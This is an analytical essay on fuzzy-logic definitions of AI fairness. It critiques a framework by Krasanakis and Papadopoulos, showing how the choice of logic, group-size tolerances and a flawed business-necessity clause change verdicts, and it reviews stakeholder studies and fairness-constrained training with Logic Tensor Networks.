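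With a simpler function, the researchers could at least tell when it was wrong. For instance, e could be a weighted average of the two measures. One minus the ratio would need a weight of 0.25 to match the second row, but 0.6 to match the fifth. No single weight fits both, so the stakeholders must be responding to something that a weighted average leaves out, and the researchers could ask them what it is. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos say that more research is needed on how many answers a given model requires.

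### What people choose to measure

Both measures in the questionnaire compare selection rates, so they measure demographic parity. When researchers have given real people a choice, demographic parity has been unpopular.

In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) asked 30 people without expertise in AI to assess a program that rates applicants for credit as good or bad. The program used 20 features of each applicant, such as age, savings and the purpose of the loan. In individual sessions of nearly two hours, participants chose the features on which the program should not discriminate, ranked them, and picked a fairness measure and a threshold for each. They could choose from eight existing measures or describe their own. The analysis covers 26 of the 30, because the other four wanted to judge the program by whether it used the right information about people's ability to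 repay rather than by its outcomes.

These 26 people produced 128 pairs of a feature and a measure, none of which used demographic parity. They chose counterfactual fairness most often (31 times), which tests whether a person's result stays the same when only one feature changes. They described their own measure 28 times, usually as a combination of existing ones, and chose equality of opportunity 20 times. Twenty of the 26 used different measures for different features.

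The stakeholders also wanted to protect more groups than experts usually consider. They chose about six features each on average, and the amount of credit was the only feature nobody chose. Gender and foreign-worker status were the most common choices, with 21 people choosing each, but 15 people chose whether the applicant had a registered telephone.

In *Negotiating AI fairness*, Gibin, Krasanakis and Grumodas (2025) report a similar preference from a simpler exercise for MAMMOth, an EU-funded project that is building tools to detect and reduce bias in AI. They had 48 stakeholders rank four measures by how important it was that each be equal across groups: the rate of positive decisions, the rate of correct positive decisions among people who qualify, the rate of correct negative decisions among those who do not, and overall accuracy. For financial decisions, stakeholders prioritized the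 rate of correct positive decisions among people who qualify. For identity checks, they considered all three measures of correctness important. Equal rates of positive decisions mattered less to them in both settings.

The fuzzy framework needs a property M for Proposition 4 to compare between groups, and this exercise supplies it through a ranking, which is easier to give than a number. If the hiring program's stakeholders had the same priorities, M would be "gets hired if qualified", and the rates to compare would be 0.9 and 0.7 instead of 0.6 and 0.4.

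The questionnaire could not have revealed such a preference. If two companies have the same selection rates, a network that receives only those rates must give them the same value, even if one rejects qualified applicants from group B and the other rejects only unqualified ones. Showing participants who was qualified, and also giving the network error rates, would fix this.

Counterfactual fairness does not fit Proposition 4, because it compares each person with an altered version of themselves. But stakeholders can still use it to supply e directly. If changing the recorded gender alters the result for 12 of 200 applicants, e could be 12/200, or 0.06. This would be a graded version of the test that Ignatiev and colleagues used.

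### Whether people can give stable numbers

People can evidently give numbers when asked. Luo and colleagues asked participants for the maximum unfairness they would accept, from 0 to 100 per cent. The average was 6 per cent for counterfactual fairness by age, 4.75 per cent for the same measure applied to telephones, and 3.2 per cent for equalised odds between foreign workers and others. The researchers conclude that their participants had stricter standards than experts, who commonly allow deviations of 10 or 20 per cent.

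The participants probably were strict, but their thresholds cannot be compared directly with the legal benchmark of 20 per cent, which applies to the ratio of selection rates, a measure that none of them chose. Each average also comes from only a handful of people, and the tasks did not make participants give anything up for a low threshold. A bank's customers might accept more unfairness if a stricter standard led to more mistakes or fewer loans.

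If the thresholds are taken literally, s must be very high. In Łukasiewicz logic the tolerance is 1 − s, so a tolerance of 6 per cent requires s to be 0.94. But if s is the chance of meeting a member of the group, as in the worked example, a group that makes up 5 per cent of the population gets a tolerance of 95 per cent, which hardly anyone who sets thresholds of a few per cent would accept.

Asking for the tolerance t and setting s to 1 − t would avoid the conflict, but s would then no longer explain the tolerance.

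There is less evidence on whether the numbers are stable. At the end of each session, Luo and colleagues invited participants to reconsider their priorities, and 10 of the 26 did so. Nine reordered their features, mostly by moving just one, and the tenth replaced credit history with age. These modest changes may reflect learning, since the participants had just spent an hour studying fairness measures. But the changes concern rankings, and the researchers did not ask for the thresholds a second time.

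An easy way to test whether ratings on the hiring questionnaire are stable would be to give the same people the same five cases a week later. If their ratings typically moved by 0.1, there would be little point in training a network to match them to within a millionth, as Krasanakis and Papadopoulos do.

Some people may object to giving a single number. Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, asked 18 people to create their own fairness criteria for a similar credit program. Most thresholds were between 0 and 20 per cent. Sixteen people used a fixed cut-off, while the other two rejected the idea and set several thresholds for different situations. Graded truth values would suit these two well.

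### Concerns about how the system decides

The 18 participants in this study first explained in their own words what fairness meant to them. They then saw the same eight existing measures as examples and used a program to turn their ideas into criteria that a computer could check. When participants could not express an idea with the program, the researchers helped formulate it and wrote the code during the session.

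The participants produced 47 criteria:

| Type of criterion | Criteria | People |
|---|---|---|
| An existing outcome measure | 15 | 8 |
| A combination of existing outcome measures | 8 | 6 |
| A new outcome measure | 6 | 5 |
| A rule about how the model uses information | 18 | 12 |

The last row contains procedural criteria, which concern how a system reaches its decisions rather than what it decides. Ten of the 18 exclude certain features. One participant, for example, wanted a model trained without gender, foreign-worker status or telephones. The other eight are more complicated. One allows the model to receive gender and age but requires it to give them no weight and to give credit history more weight than any other feature.

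Luo and colleagues designed the study of 26 people to examine outcomes, so procedural concerns were less visible in it. They left out the four participants who thought mainly about which information the model should use, and some answers from three others. When participants could choose freely, two-thirds created at least one procedural criterion.

The standard formula for bias has no obvious place for such criteria. Suppose a program hires exactly half of each group but uses gender to do so. If e compares the selection rates, it is 0, so the bias is 0 and the program counts as completely fair. The free statement F can only lower the bias, so it cannot change this result.

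One remedy is to change the meaning of E. "The system treats the groups differently" is vague enough to cover "the system uses gender in its decisions", and its truth value could depend on how much weight gender has. This works for criteria that concern a group, but not for a rule such as "credit history must matter most", which mentions no group. A logician could write that rule as a separate statement and require both it and Fair to be true. Basic Logic allows this, and Krasanakis and Papadopoulos say that users may replace any of their propositions. But stakeholders would then be changing the definition, rather than only supplying numbers for one that experts wrote once.

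A procedural rule cannot replace an outcome measure, because a program that never receives an applicant's gender can still hire men and women at very different rates. Eight of the 18 participants created criteria of both types.

Some concerns have even less to do with the formula. Gibin and colleagues held six workshops and collected 171 complete survey responses, mainly from groups at risk of discrimination, such as migrants, ethnic minorities and women at risk of social exclusion. The sample was not meant to be representative. Participants wanted a human to make the final decision and wanted personal circumstances to be considered. Some experts the researchers interviewed objected to the purpose of certain systems, such as facial recognition, which they considered unfair however evenly it works. One could assign a truth value to "this system should not exist", but measuring disparities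 between groups would not help determine it.

### Dividing the work

Krasanakis and Papadopoulos expect several professions to share the work. Logicians write the definitions, with policymakers' help where necessary. Social scientists consult the stakeholders and determine the truth values. Computer scientists then put the definition and the values into a program. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos argue that this is no harder than other collaborations on fairness between disciplines, and that it produces definitions others can reuse. They admit that numbers may be harder to collect than opinions, so social scientists may have to convert opinions into numbers, which introduces their own subjectivity.

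The MAMMOth project gives some idea of how such a collaboration works in practice. Gibin and colleagues interviewed 29 experts, including 17 from the social sciences and 10 from computer science. Both groups thought that fairness depends on the context and that stakeholders should be involved. They disagreed about whether fairness can be turned into formulas, since the social scientists did not believe it could be fully computed. One interviewee said that lenders wanted a program to be systematic, while their customers wanted it to be compassionate.

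For the ranking exercise, computer scientists first selected suitable fairness measures and split them into simple parts. They then worked with social scientists to turn these parts into options that required no mathematics. Gibin and colleagues suggest that stakeholders' feedback could also determine how to compare the chosen rates and how much bias to accept, and cite a 2025 preprint on fuzzy definitions of fairness for this idea. The method evidently works for the questions put to stakeholders, but the experts chose the four quantities before the 48 stakeholders ranked them. None of the four reflects the wish for human judgement or flexibility that came up in the workshops.

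The article and Gibin's *Altering Power Relations in Defining AI Fairness* (2025) both treat this as a matter of power. Computer scientists have more influence than social scientists over how the technology develops, and experts have more than the people it affects. The fuzzy framework doesn't remove this imbalance, because whoever writes the definition decides which beliefs it can include. It would help to let stakeholders comment on the definition before asking them for numbers.

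Working closely with stakeholders seems to produce better-informed answers, but it is slow. The 18 participants who created their own criteria scored an average of 88.9 out of 100 on a later test of fairness concepts. They rated the overall workload as fairly low, although they found the task mentally demanding. Each needed about 95 minutes with researchers who could explain the measures and write code on the spot, and Luo and colleagues concede that individual sessions are impractical on a large scale. A short online questionnaire could reach far more people, but many would rate discrimination without having thought much about what they meant by it.

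Researchers also need rules for converting opinions into numbers. Suppose a stakeholder says that a set of hiring results "looks fairly bad". With s at 0.8 in Łukasiewicz logic, a social scientist who records this as 0.6 instead of 0.4 doubles the worst-case bias from 0.2 to 0.4. A membership function written as a simple table, with a value for each of a few phrases, would allow this step to be inspected. The researchers would have to draw up the table before the interviews and show it to the stakeholders, who could then object to the numbers as well as the words.

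## Does the choice of logic change the verdict?

The invented questionnaire about hiring, by Krasanakis and Papadopoulos, ends with a verdict on one set of results. Their neural network gives discrimination a value of 0.19, and group membership has a value of 0.05 because the group makes up 5 per cent of the population. They work out fairness only in Gödel logic, and with an extra clause about business necessity that turns out to decide the answer by itself. Without the clause, the same two numbers give these results in the three logics:

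| Logic | Worst-case bias | Fairness (strong negation of bias) | One minus bias (weak negation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | min(0.05, 0.19) = 0.05 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Product | 0.05 × 0.19 = 0.0095 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Łukasiewicz | max(0.05 + 0.19 − 1, 0) = 0 | 1 | 1 |

Switching from Gödel or Product logic to Łukasiewicz logic changes the verdict from completely unfair to completely fair, even though the beliefs about the group and the discrimination are the same in every row.

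### All-or-nothing fairness

Most of this disagreement comes from strong negation, which in Gödel and Product logic treats a bias of 0.0095 the same as a bias of 0.95. The values in the last column, which use weak negation, differ by at most 0.05.

Krasanakis and Papadopoulos recognise this and advise developers to minimise bias instead, and to assess fairness only at the end. The advice is sensible, but it brings back the weak negation, which they had rejected because it made fairness artificially easy to improve.

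Minimising bias works only if the bias changes when discrimination does, and for small s it often doesn't. Suppose s is 0.05 and a developer reduces e from 0.9 to 0.1. In Product logic, the worst-case bias falls from 0.045 to 0.005. In Gödel logic it stays at 0.05, because the minimum ignores e whenever e is above s. In Łukasiewicz logic it stays at 0, because both values of e are within the tolerance. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (2020) points out that the slope of the Łukasiewicz "and" is zero on as much as half of its domain. With s at 0.05, the slope is zero for 95 per cent of the values of e.

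At the other extreme, when s is 1, the worst-case bias equals e in all three logics. The fairness values still differ because the logics define negation differently. When e is 0.19, fairness is 0.81 in Łukasiewicz logic and 0 in the other two.

The choice of logic can also change which of two systems is less biased. Suppose a company can choose between the hiring program from the earlier sections, which selects 60 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B, and a more selective program that selects 10 per cent and 5 per cent. If e comes from comparing the selection rates in each logic, and s is 0.9, the worst-case biases are:

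| Logic | 60% and 40% | 10% and 5% | Less biased program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 0.60 | 0.90 | the first |
| Product | 0.30 | 0.45 | the first |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.10 | 0 | the second |

This reversal cannot happen if stakeholders rate the discrimination directly and s is the same for both systems. The result of a t-norm never falls when one of its inputs rises, so the system with the lower e never has the higher bias in any of the logics. Direct ratings therefore make the choice of logic less risky, if the ratings are reliable.

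### Small groups

If s is a group's share of the population, a group with a 5 per cent share has a Łukasiewicz tolerance of 0.95. A company could then hire 95 per cent of majority applicants and no minority applicants and still count as unbiased. A group would have to make up 80 per cent of the population to get the customary tolerance of 0.2.

The same gap can also count as bias against the majority, even if the majority gets more of the jobs, because the absolute difference between two rates is the same whichever group comes first. If the rates differ by 0.3, the bias is 0 against the 5 per cent group and 0.95 + 0.3 − 1 = 0.25 against the other 95 per cent. Requiring fairness to both groups would catch this gap, but it would still tolerate any gap up to the smaller group's share of the population, which is 0.05 here and 0.5 when the groups are the same size. It is hard to see why a gap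 of 50 percentage points should be acceptable just because the population is evenly divided.

Other researchers deliberately weight disparities by group size. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, take the difference between a group's acceptance rate and the overall rate, multiply it by the group's share of the population, and require the result to be at most γ, a limit that somebody has to choose. This has the same form as worst-case bias in Product logic, s × e, except that e is an absolute difference and a little bias is acceptable. With γ at 0.01, the largest acceptable disparities compare with the Łukasiewicz tolerances as follows:

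| Group's share | Łukasiewicz tolerance | Limit with γ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 1 (no limit) |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.02 |

Both rules are more lenient towards disparities that affect small groups, but the product rule is far stricter for all except the very smallest.

Kearns and colleagues justify the weight on statistical grounds, because nobody can reliably estimate a rate from a handful of people. *COVAriance-Induced Fairness Gap Penalty for Subgroup-Fair Clustering* (2026) gives the example of a program that sorts people into two clusters of equal size. A subgroup of one person must fall entirely in one cluster, so its distribution looks extremely unbalanced however good the program is. Multiplying the gap by the subgroup's share, which is 1/n for n people, stops that person from dominating the result.

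In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) object to weighting disparities by group size. They propose "minimal justice", which requires that the standard of fairness be no lower for some groups than for others. Under size weights, a group a tenth as large can suffer ten times the disparity, and small groups often include those that have historically faced discrimination.

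They also point out that weighting creates a perverse incentive, because a developer can appear fairer by leaving people out of the data. Suppose a model is accurate for 15 per cent of a group and 85 per cent of people overall, a gap of 0.7. If the group makes up 1 per cent of the data, the weighted disparity is 0.007. If researchers collect more data until the group makes up 20 per cent, the weighted disparity rises to 0.14 (the paper misprints this as 0.014), although the model is no worse. The Łukasiewicz formula creates the same incentive if s is the group's share of the data set, because a gap of 0.7 then counts as bias only when the group exceeds 30 per cent of the data.

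Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026) still weight subgroups by size in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, where they use the measure of Kearns and colleagues to find the most unfairly treated subgroup and limit the bias against it. They acknowledge that neglecting subgroups with little data is a weakness, but argue that the subgroups that can be checked are still worth checking. They also appeal to the philosopher John Rawls's concern for the most disadvantaged, which fits poorly with the weights. A group with a share of 1 per cent and a disparity of 0.9 scores 0.009, while one with a share of 40 per cent and a disparity of 0.05 scores 0.02, so the search would pick the larger group.

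A better approach is to let a group's size affect how sure we are of a disparity, not how large a disparity we accept. Himmelreich and colleagues sketch two tests that require a model to reach the same level of performance for every group. The "optimist" presumes the model is fair until the data show otherwise, and the "pessimist" presumes it is unfair. Suppose the required accuracy is 0.7 and the model is right about 12 of the 20 people in a group. Their formula puts the group's accuracy between about 0.42 and 0.78. Because this range includes 0.7, the optimist accepts the model and the pessimist rejects it. With 600 correct out of 1,000, the range is 0.57 to 0.63, and both reject it. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, 2025) also adapts the statistical method to group size, with a separate estimator for very small groups.

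The fuzzy framework could adopt this approach by setting s to 1 and using the free statement F for the evidence, such as "chance does not explain the gap". A small sample would then reduce the bias because it provides weak evidence. Like the optimist's test, this gives the system the benefit of the doubt, but the doubt would shrink as data accumulated.

The tolerances that people choose are also far from 0.95. In *EARN Fairness* (2024), 18 participants set thresholds averaging 9.28 per cent for groups and 13 per cent for subgroups. They were slightly more lenient about subgroups, perhaps because these combine several features.

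Krasanakis and Papadopoulos can reply that s need not be a population share. Reading it as social separation would protect small, isolated minorities, but it has costs of its own:

- Well-integrated groups lose protection. Most women live and work alongside men, so stakeholders might give women a separation of 0.3. The tolerance would then be 0.7, and a company that hired 90 per cent of the men who applied and 20 per cent of the women would be completely fair.
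- The explanation of the tolerance stops making sense. It was supposed to be the degree to which the system does *not* encounter a member of the group, but most people encounter members of an isolated group less often, not more.
- Population shares are available from a census, whereas stakeholders would have to negotiate the separation of every group, and whoever won that negotiation would largely settle the verdict.

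They also mention the possibility that the system will make a prediction about a member of the group. If this means only that members can apply, s could be 1 for every group. All groups would then have the same standard, but Łukasiewicz logic would lose the tolerance that made it attractive.

### The "business necessity" clause

Some disparities may have a legitimate business reason. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos try to allow for this with a new statement, B, for "business necessity". They want business necessity, when it occurs for members of the group, never to imply discrimination. They therefore add this clause to the free statement F:

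¬((B & S) → E)

The clause makes every system completely fair, whatever the data. The proof takes three steps and works in any logic that obeys the axioms of Basic Logic:

1. "X and Y" always implies X. In particular, "E and (B & S)" implies E.
2. Another axiom, also in the list given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, allows this to be rearranged as E → ((B & S) → E). If discrimination is true, then anything at all implies it. The truth value of (B & S) → E is therefore at least e.
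3. The formula for bias joins E to the strong negation of (B & S) → E. A statement and its strong negation can never be even partly true together, and E is no truer than the statement negated here. The result is always 0.

Bias is therefore 0 and fairness is 1. A company that hired every applicant from group A and nobody from group B would pass.

The mistake is easier to see in classical logic, where denying "if there is a business necessity, there is discrimination" means asserting that there is a business necessity and no discrimination. The formula for bias then requires discrimination to be both present and absent.

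Krasanakis and Papadopoulos noticed that their example came out as completely fair, and they warn that complicated clauses can have unforeseen effects. They attribute the result to the value of B, saying that any value above 0 produces it. But a value of exactly 0 produces it too, because a conditional with a false condition is fully true and its strong negation is 0. They set B to 0.1 and later to 0.3, which makes no difference for the same reason. The clause would excuse even a company that had no business reason.

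A simple repair is to make F the weak negation of B, so that bias requires the absence of a business necessity. With B at 0.1, F is 0.9. In Gödel logic, the example's bias is then the minimum of 0.05, 0.19 and 0.9, which is 0.05, and fairness drops from 1 to 0. Strong negation would not work, because in Gödel and Product logic any business necessity above 0 would reduce F to 0, and no disparity would then count as bias.

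Switching from Gödel logic to Product logic, which fits the imagined stakeholders' answer better, would lower the bias under the repaired clause from 0.05 to about 0.009. Fairness would still be 1 with the original clause and 0 with the repaired one.

Elicitation cannot reveal that a formula is broken, because the stakeholders supply only the numbers. Testing this definition on a few extreme cases, such as a company that hires nobody from one group, would have exposed the error immediately.

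### Several groups at once

Most systems affect more than two groups, each with its own bias. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos offer three ways to combine the biases into a single verdict:

- **Strong fairness** joins the strong negations of all the biases with "and".
- **Absence of bias** joins their weak negations with "and".
- **The worst-off rule** takes the smallest value of one minus bias. They name it after Rawls.

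The first is never truer than the second, and the second is never truer than the third. For ten groups with a bias of 0.1 each, they give:

| | Gödel | Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong fairness | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Absence of bias | 0.9 | 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 | 0 |
| Worst-off rule | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

In Łukasiewicz logic, absence of bias is one minus the sum of the biases, or 0 if that is negative, so ten small biases can reduce it to 0. Strong fairness has the same value because the two negations coincide in this logic.

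The choice of logic can determine whether treating many groups slightly unfairly ranks above or below treating one group very unfairly. Suppose we compare this system, which has a bias of 0.1 against each of ten groups, with one that has a bias of 0.5 against one group and none against the other nine. The second system scores 0.5 for absence of bias in all three logics. The first scores higher in Gödel logic (0.9 against 0.5) but lower in Product logic (0.35 against 0.5) and Łukasiewicz logic (0 against 0.5). People disagree about such trade-offs for moral reasons, but stakeholders asked whether "a kernel of truth always remains" could not tell from the question that their answer settles one.

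In Product and Łukasiewicz logic, the score also depends on how many groups we divide the population into. If we split a group with a bias of 0.1 into two subgroups with the same bias, absence of bias falls from 0.9 to 0.81 in Product logic and 0.8 in Łukasiewicz logic, even though the system treats everyone as before. Himmelreich and colleagues give an example in which three yes-or-no attributes, one attribute with three values, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities produce 2,592 combinations. If each combination had a bias of 0.001, absence of bias would be 0.999 in Gödel logic, about 0.07 in Product logic and 0 in Łukasiewicz logic.

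Economists avoid this effect by averaging. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) describes three ways to combine people's utilities into a measure of social welfare: the ordinary average, the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n values) and the minimum. These correspond closely to the Łukasiewicz, Product and Gödel versions of "and", but all three give 0.9 when ten groups each score 0.9. Using a geometric mean would make Product scores comparable between systems with different numbers of groups, but the result would no longer be the truth value of "there is no bias against the first group, and none against the second, and so on", which becomes harder to satisfy as groups are added.

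Checking only a few broad groups can miss unfairness at their intersections. Kearns and colleagues imagine a population divided evenly and independently by race and gender, in which a program accepts all black men and white women but rejects all black women and white men. The program accepts half of each racial group and half of each gender, so comparing acceptance rates by race alone or by gender alone shows perfect parity.

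If s is a population share, this bias does not show up in Łukasiewicz logic even when someone checks the intersections. The acceptance rate for black women is 0, compared with two-thirds for everybody else. With a share of 0.25, the worst-case bias is 0.25 + 0.67 − 1, which is negative and so counts as 0. The other three subgroups have the same gap and the same share, so the program is completely fair by all three combined rules. In Product logic, the bias against black women is 0.25, and strong fairness is 0.

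### Rawls and the minimum

Rawls's difference principle allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos credit a 2018 paper by T. Suzuki with first linking the principle to Gödel logic. The link is natural because the Gödel "and" is the minimum, so a combined statement is only as true as its least true part. But the worst-off rule doesn't require Gödel logic, because every logic based on a continuous t-norm can express the minimum. Gödel logic is special only in that absence of bias and the worst-off rule are the same in that logic.

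A larger problem is what the rule takes the minimum of. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) explains that the difference principle maximises what the least advantaged group has in absolute terms. Bias measures how much groups differ, so the two can favour opposite changes. Consider three versions of the hiring program, with s at 1 in Łukasiewicz logic:

| Selection rates | Worst-off rule (one minus bias) | Rate for the worse-off group |
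|---|---|---|
| 70% and 45% | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 30% and 30% | 1 | 0.30 |

The worst-off rule ranks the last version highest, although both groups get fewer jobs in it. This ranking is open to what philosophers call the levelling-down objection to equality. If getting hired is what matters to the applicants, the difference principle would select the first version, which has the largest gap. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos concede that their use of the principle for groups is atypical, but they think it may suit some settings.

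Taking the minimum of the benefits themselves would be closer to Rawls. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) does this by calculating each group's expected utility under a decision policy and judging the policy by the lowest. The equivalent in fuzzy logic is to take the statement "members of this group get hired" for each group and join these statements with the Gödel "and", which gives the lowest selection rate. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos propose one minus that rate as the formula for Gödel discrimination, so a designer who wants to follow Rawls could still use their formula.

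However, selection rates are not always the right benefit to measure. *Measuring the right thing* (2025) discusses Stefan Buijsman's argument about lending, where loans that people cannot repay do by far the most financial damage. Giving more loans to the worst-off group could therefore make its members poorer. Rawls's principle would then apply to their finances, and equal selection rates would matter only as far as they improved those finances.

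Even with the right benefit, the minimum depends only on the worst-off. A system with a bias of 0.3 against one group scores 0.7, and so does a system with a bias of 0.3 against ten groups. Such ties can be common. *Pessimistic Evaluation* (2024) compared the search systems entered in a 2021 competition by their worst results and found that 83 per cent of the entries tied. The usual remedy is leximin, a rule that compares the worst-off first, then the second worst-off if those are equal, and so on. It ranks the system that is biased against only one group higher. Leximin produces a ranking, not a truth value, so a company can use it to choose between two programs but not to judge whether either is fair.

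## Can fuzzy fairness rules train models and rate data sets?

Krasanakis and Papadopoulos tried their definitions only on invented and synthetic data. Other researchers have applied fuzzy logic to real records of incomes, loans and arrests, either to train models that treat groups more similarly or to look for problems in data before training. These researchers almost never asked the people affected for a truth value, so their results are evidence about the techniques rather than about anyone's beliefs.

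### Training a network to satisfy rules

A neural network normally learns by reducing its loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. In a Logic Tensor Network, the loss comes from written rules, and training adjusts the network to make the rules as true as possible. Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020), in *Logic Tensor Networks*, describe how this works:

1. A list of numbers, such as age and income, represents each person.
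2. A statement about a person, such as "x is a good credit risk", is a function that turns those numbers into a truth value. The function can be a neural network.
3. Fuzzy versions of "and", "not" and "if ... then" combine these values.
4. "For all x" combines the truth values for everyone in the data into a single value, for example by averaging them.

Small changes to the network cause small changes in the truth values of most rules, so a computer can work out how to adjust the network to make the rules truer. Badreddine and colleagues interpret a truth value as the system's degree of confidence in a statement, which is closer to a probability than to Zadeh's grades of membership.

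Greco, Alberici and colleagues (2023), in *Declarative Encoding of Fairness in Logic Tensor Networks*, used this method to train fairer classifiers. They wanted users to be able to state a fairness requirement as a readable rule instead of rewriting the training code. Two of their rules concern accuracy: everyone with a positive outcome in the records should get a positive prediction, and nobody with a negative outcome should. The third concerns fairness:

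∀x (Priv(x) → C(x)) ↔ ∀x (Unpriv(x) → C(x))

Here C(x) means that x gets a positive prediction, Priv(x) means that x is in the privileged group, and Unpriv(x) means that x is in the unprivileged group. The rule requires the statement "everyone in the privileged group gets a positive prediction" to be exactly as true as the same statement about the unprivileged group.

In classical logic this rule would be nearly useless. Both statements are false as soon as one person in each group gets a negative prediction, and two false statements are equivalent, so almost every program would pass. The fuzzy version works because "for all" can be partly true. Greco and colleagues calculate it as

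1 − (the average of (1 − xᵢ)ᵖ)^(1/p),

where the xᵢ are the truth values for individual people and p controls how strict the rule is. If four people have the values 1, 1, 1 and 0.2, the result is 0.8 when p is 1 and 0.6 when p is 2, and it approaches the minimum of 0.2 as p grows. They got their best results with p at 1, which gives the ordinary average.

Read literally, however, the rule expresses demographic parity only if the groups are the same size. "If x is privileged, x gets a positive prediction" is wholly true of everyone who is not privileged, and the average includes them too. Suppose 200 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for jobs, and a program rejects 60 from each group. Both sides of the rule have a truth value of 1 − 60/300 = 0.8, so the rule is wholly true, although the program accepts 70 per cent of group A and only 40 per cent of group B.

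In the experiments, the groups' rates did become nearly equal, so the program presumably averages within each group or trains on equal numbers from both. The rule should make this explicit, and it could do so with Badreddine and colleagues' guarded quantifier, a notation that limits "for all x" to people who meet a condition. Each side of the rule is then the average prediction for one group, and the rule becomes the statement M(S) ↔ M(S′) from the framework's fourth proposition.

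### Why Gödel logic worked best

Greco and colleagues compared several fuzzy versions of "if ... then". All of them could bring the groups close to parity, but only the Gödel version did so without a noticeable loss of accuracy. They had expected this because the Gödel version repairs a false "if x is privileged, x gets a positive prediction" only by changing the prediction. The other way to repair it is to change x's group, but a person's group is fixed.

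This explanation cannot be right for the conditionals inside the rule, because their condition is group membership, which is always 0 or 1 here. All the usual versions of "if ... then" give the truth value of the conclusion when the condition is exactly 1, and give 1 when the condition is 0, so the choice between them makes no difference to these conditionals.

The difference must come from the two-way arrow, which compares two averages that are usually between 0 and 1. In Łukasiewicz logic its truth value depends on the gap between the averages, and in Product logic on their ratio, so training can make the rule truer by raising the lower average or by lowering the higher one. In Gödel logic the value is the lower average, so only raising that average helps. Gödel logic measures discrimination poorly, but it has the advantage of not levelling down during training.

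### What the fairness rule achieved

The experiments used three standard data sets. Adult has 45,222 people and records whether each earns more than $50,000 a year. COMPAS has 7,918 records of defendants, which researchers use to predict reoffending. German Credit has 1,000 loan applicants. Greco and colleagues compared men with women in Adult and German Credit, and black with white defendants in COMPAS. The table gives their results for a network with two hidden layers, averaged over five splits of the data:

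| | Adult | COMPAS | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the fairness rule | 0.805 | 0.631 | 0.675 |
| Accuracy with the rule | 0.823 | 0.643 | 0.699 |
| Ratio of the groups' rates, baseline | 0.362 | 0.805 | 0.907 |
| Ratio with the rule | 0.949 | 0.957 | 0.966 |
| Difference between the rates, baseline | 0.200 | 0.095 | 0.067 |
| Difference with the rule | 0.012 | 0.020 | 0.021 |

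The final disparities are small, and the result for Adult is impressive because the women's rate in that data set is little more than a third of the men's. The size of the improvement is less certain. Greco and colleagues present the baseline as the same network without the fairness rule, but its ratios and differences are identical to those in the original records on all three data sets. A network that is wrong about a fifth to a third of the time would be very unlikely to match them all to three decimal places. The table therefore seems to compare the model trained with the rule to the records, and the network without the rule may have been more or less biased than the records.

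It is also odd that accuracy rose in every case, because the records do not have parity, so a model with parity cannot match them perfectly. Greco and colleagues suggest that the plain network was overfitting, or memorising quirks of the training data, and that the fairness rule reduced this. If so, a better-tuned plain network might have been more accurate than both of the networks tested. The German Credit result is weak in any case. Of the 1,000 applicants, 700 count as good risks, so a program that approved everybody would have an accuracy of 0.70 and perfect parity.

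The comparison with other methods uses published results instead of new runs of the competing programs. On the Adult data set, a fair neural network classifier called FNNC did better on both the ratio and the difference, while the logical method had the highest accuracy. Because FNNC builds its constraint directly into the loss, the main advantage of the logical method here is that people can read and change the rule.

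A user can also set how strongly the rule applies by weighting it against the accuracy rules. On Adult, a weight of about 2.7 brought both measures close to equality while accuracy stayed fairly stable. According to Greco and colleagues, this is probably because the rule mostly changed predictions for people near the cut-off whom the network had already misclassified.

The weight controls how much training favours the rule over accuracy, but it does not set a tolerance for disparity. The resulting disparity depends on the data, so the best weight differed from one data set to another. Stakeholders who would accept a difference of 0.05 cannot convert that limit into a weight. The researchers would have to train the network with a range of weights and keep one that met the limit.

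No stakeholder supplied a value in these experiments. The researchers wrote the rule and chose the groups and weights. They picked demographic parity because it is technically convenient, common in legal discussions and easy to compare with earlier work, but none of the 26 participants in the credit study by Luo and colleagues chose it. Greco and colleagues say that their method could be extended to equalised odds, which would better test whether the method can express what people want.

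An earlier system by Wagner and d'Avila Garcez gave people a larger role. As Greco and colleagues describe it, a person inspects a trained network using Shapley values, which estimate how much each feature contributed to a prediction. If the person finds a bias, the system adds a logical rule and retrains the network, and this cycle can repeat. Stakeholders could take part without knowing any formulas if someone else translated their objections into rules.

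More recently, Shah (2026), in *In-Processing Neuro-Fuzzy Approaches for Fairness-Aware and Explainable Machine Learning*, combined fuzzy rules and neural networks in another way, by building fuzzy reasoning into the learning process. Shah reports smaller disparities between groups, with accuracy comparable to that of standard models.

### Fuzzy classifiers that trade accuracy for fairness

A classifier can also consist entirely of fuzzy rules, such as "if savings are low and the loan is long, the applicant is a bad risk". Each rule applies to a degree, which here depends on how low the savings are and how long the loan is. People can read such rules more easily than the internal numbers of a neural network.

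A research group in Osaka has developed a method for finding good sets of rules that starts with many candidate classifiers, combines and alters them at random, keeps the best, and repeats this over many generations. *Incorporating Fairness Measures into Multiobjective Fuzzy Genetics-based Machine Learning* (Nishiura, Masuyama and colleagues, 2022) added two fairness measures to a version that already accounted for performance and interpretability. *A study on fuzzy classifier design considering interpretability and fairness* (Konishi, Masuyama and Nojima, 2025) instead searched with a "quality diversity" algorithm, which collects good solutions that differ from one another.

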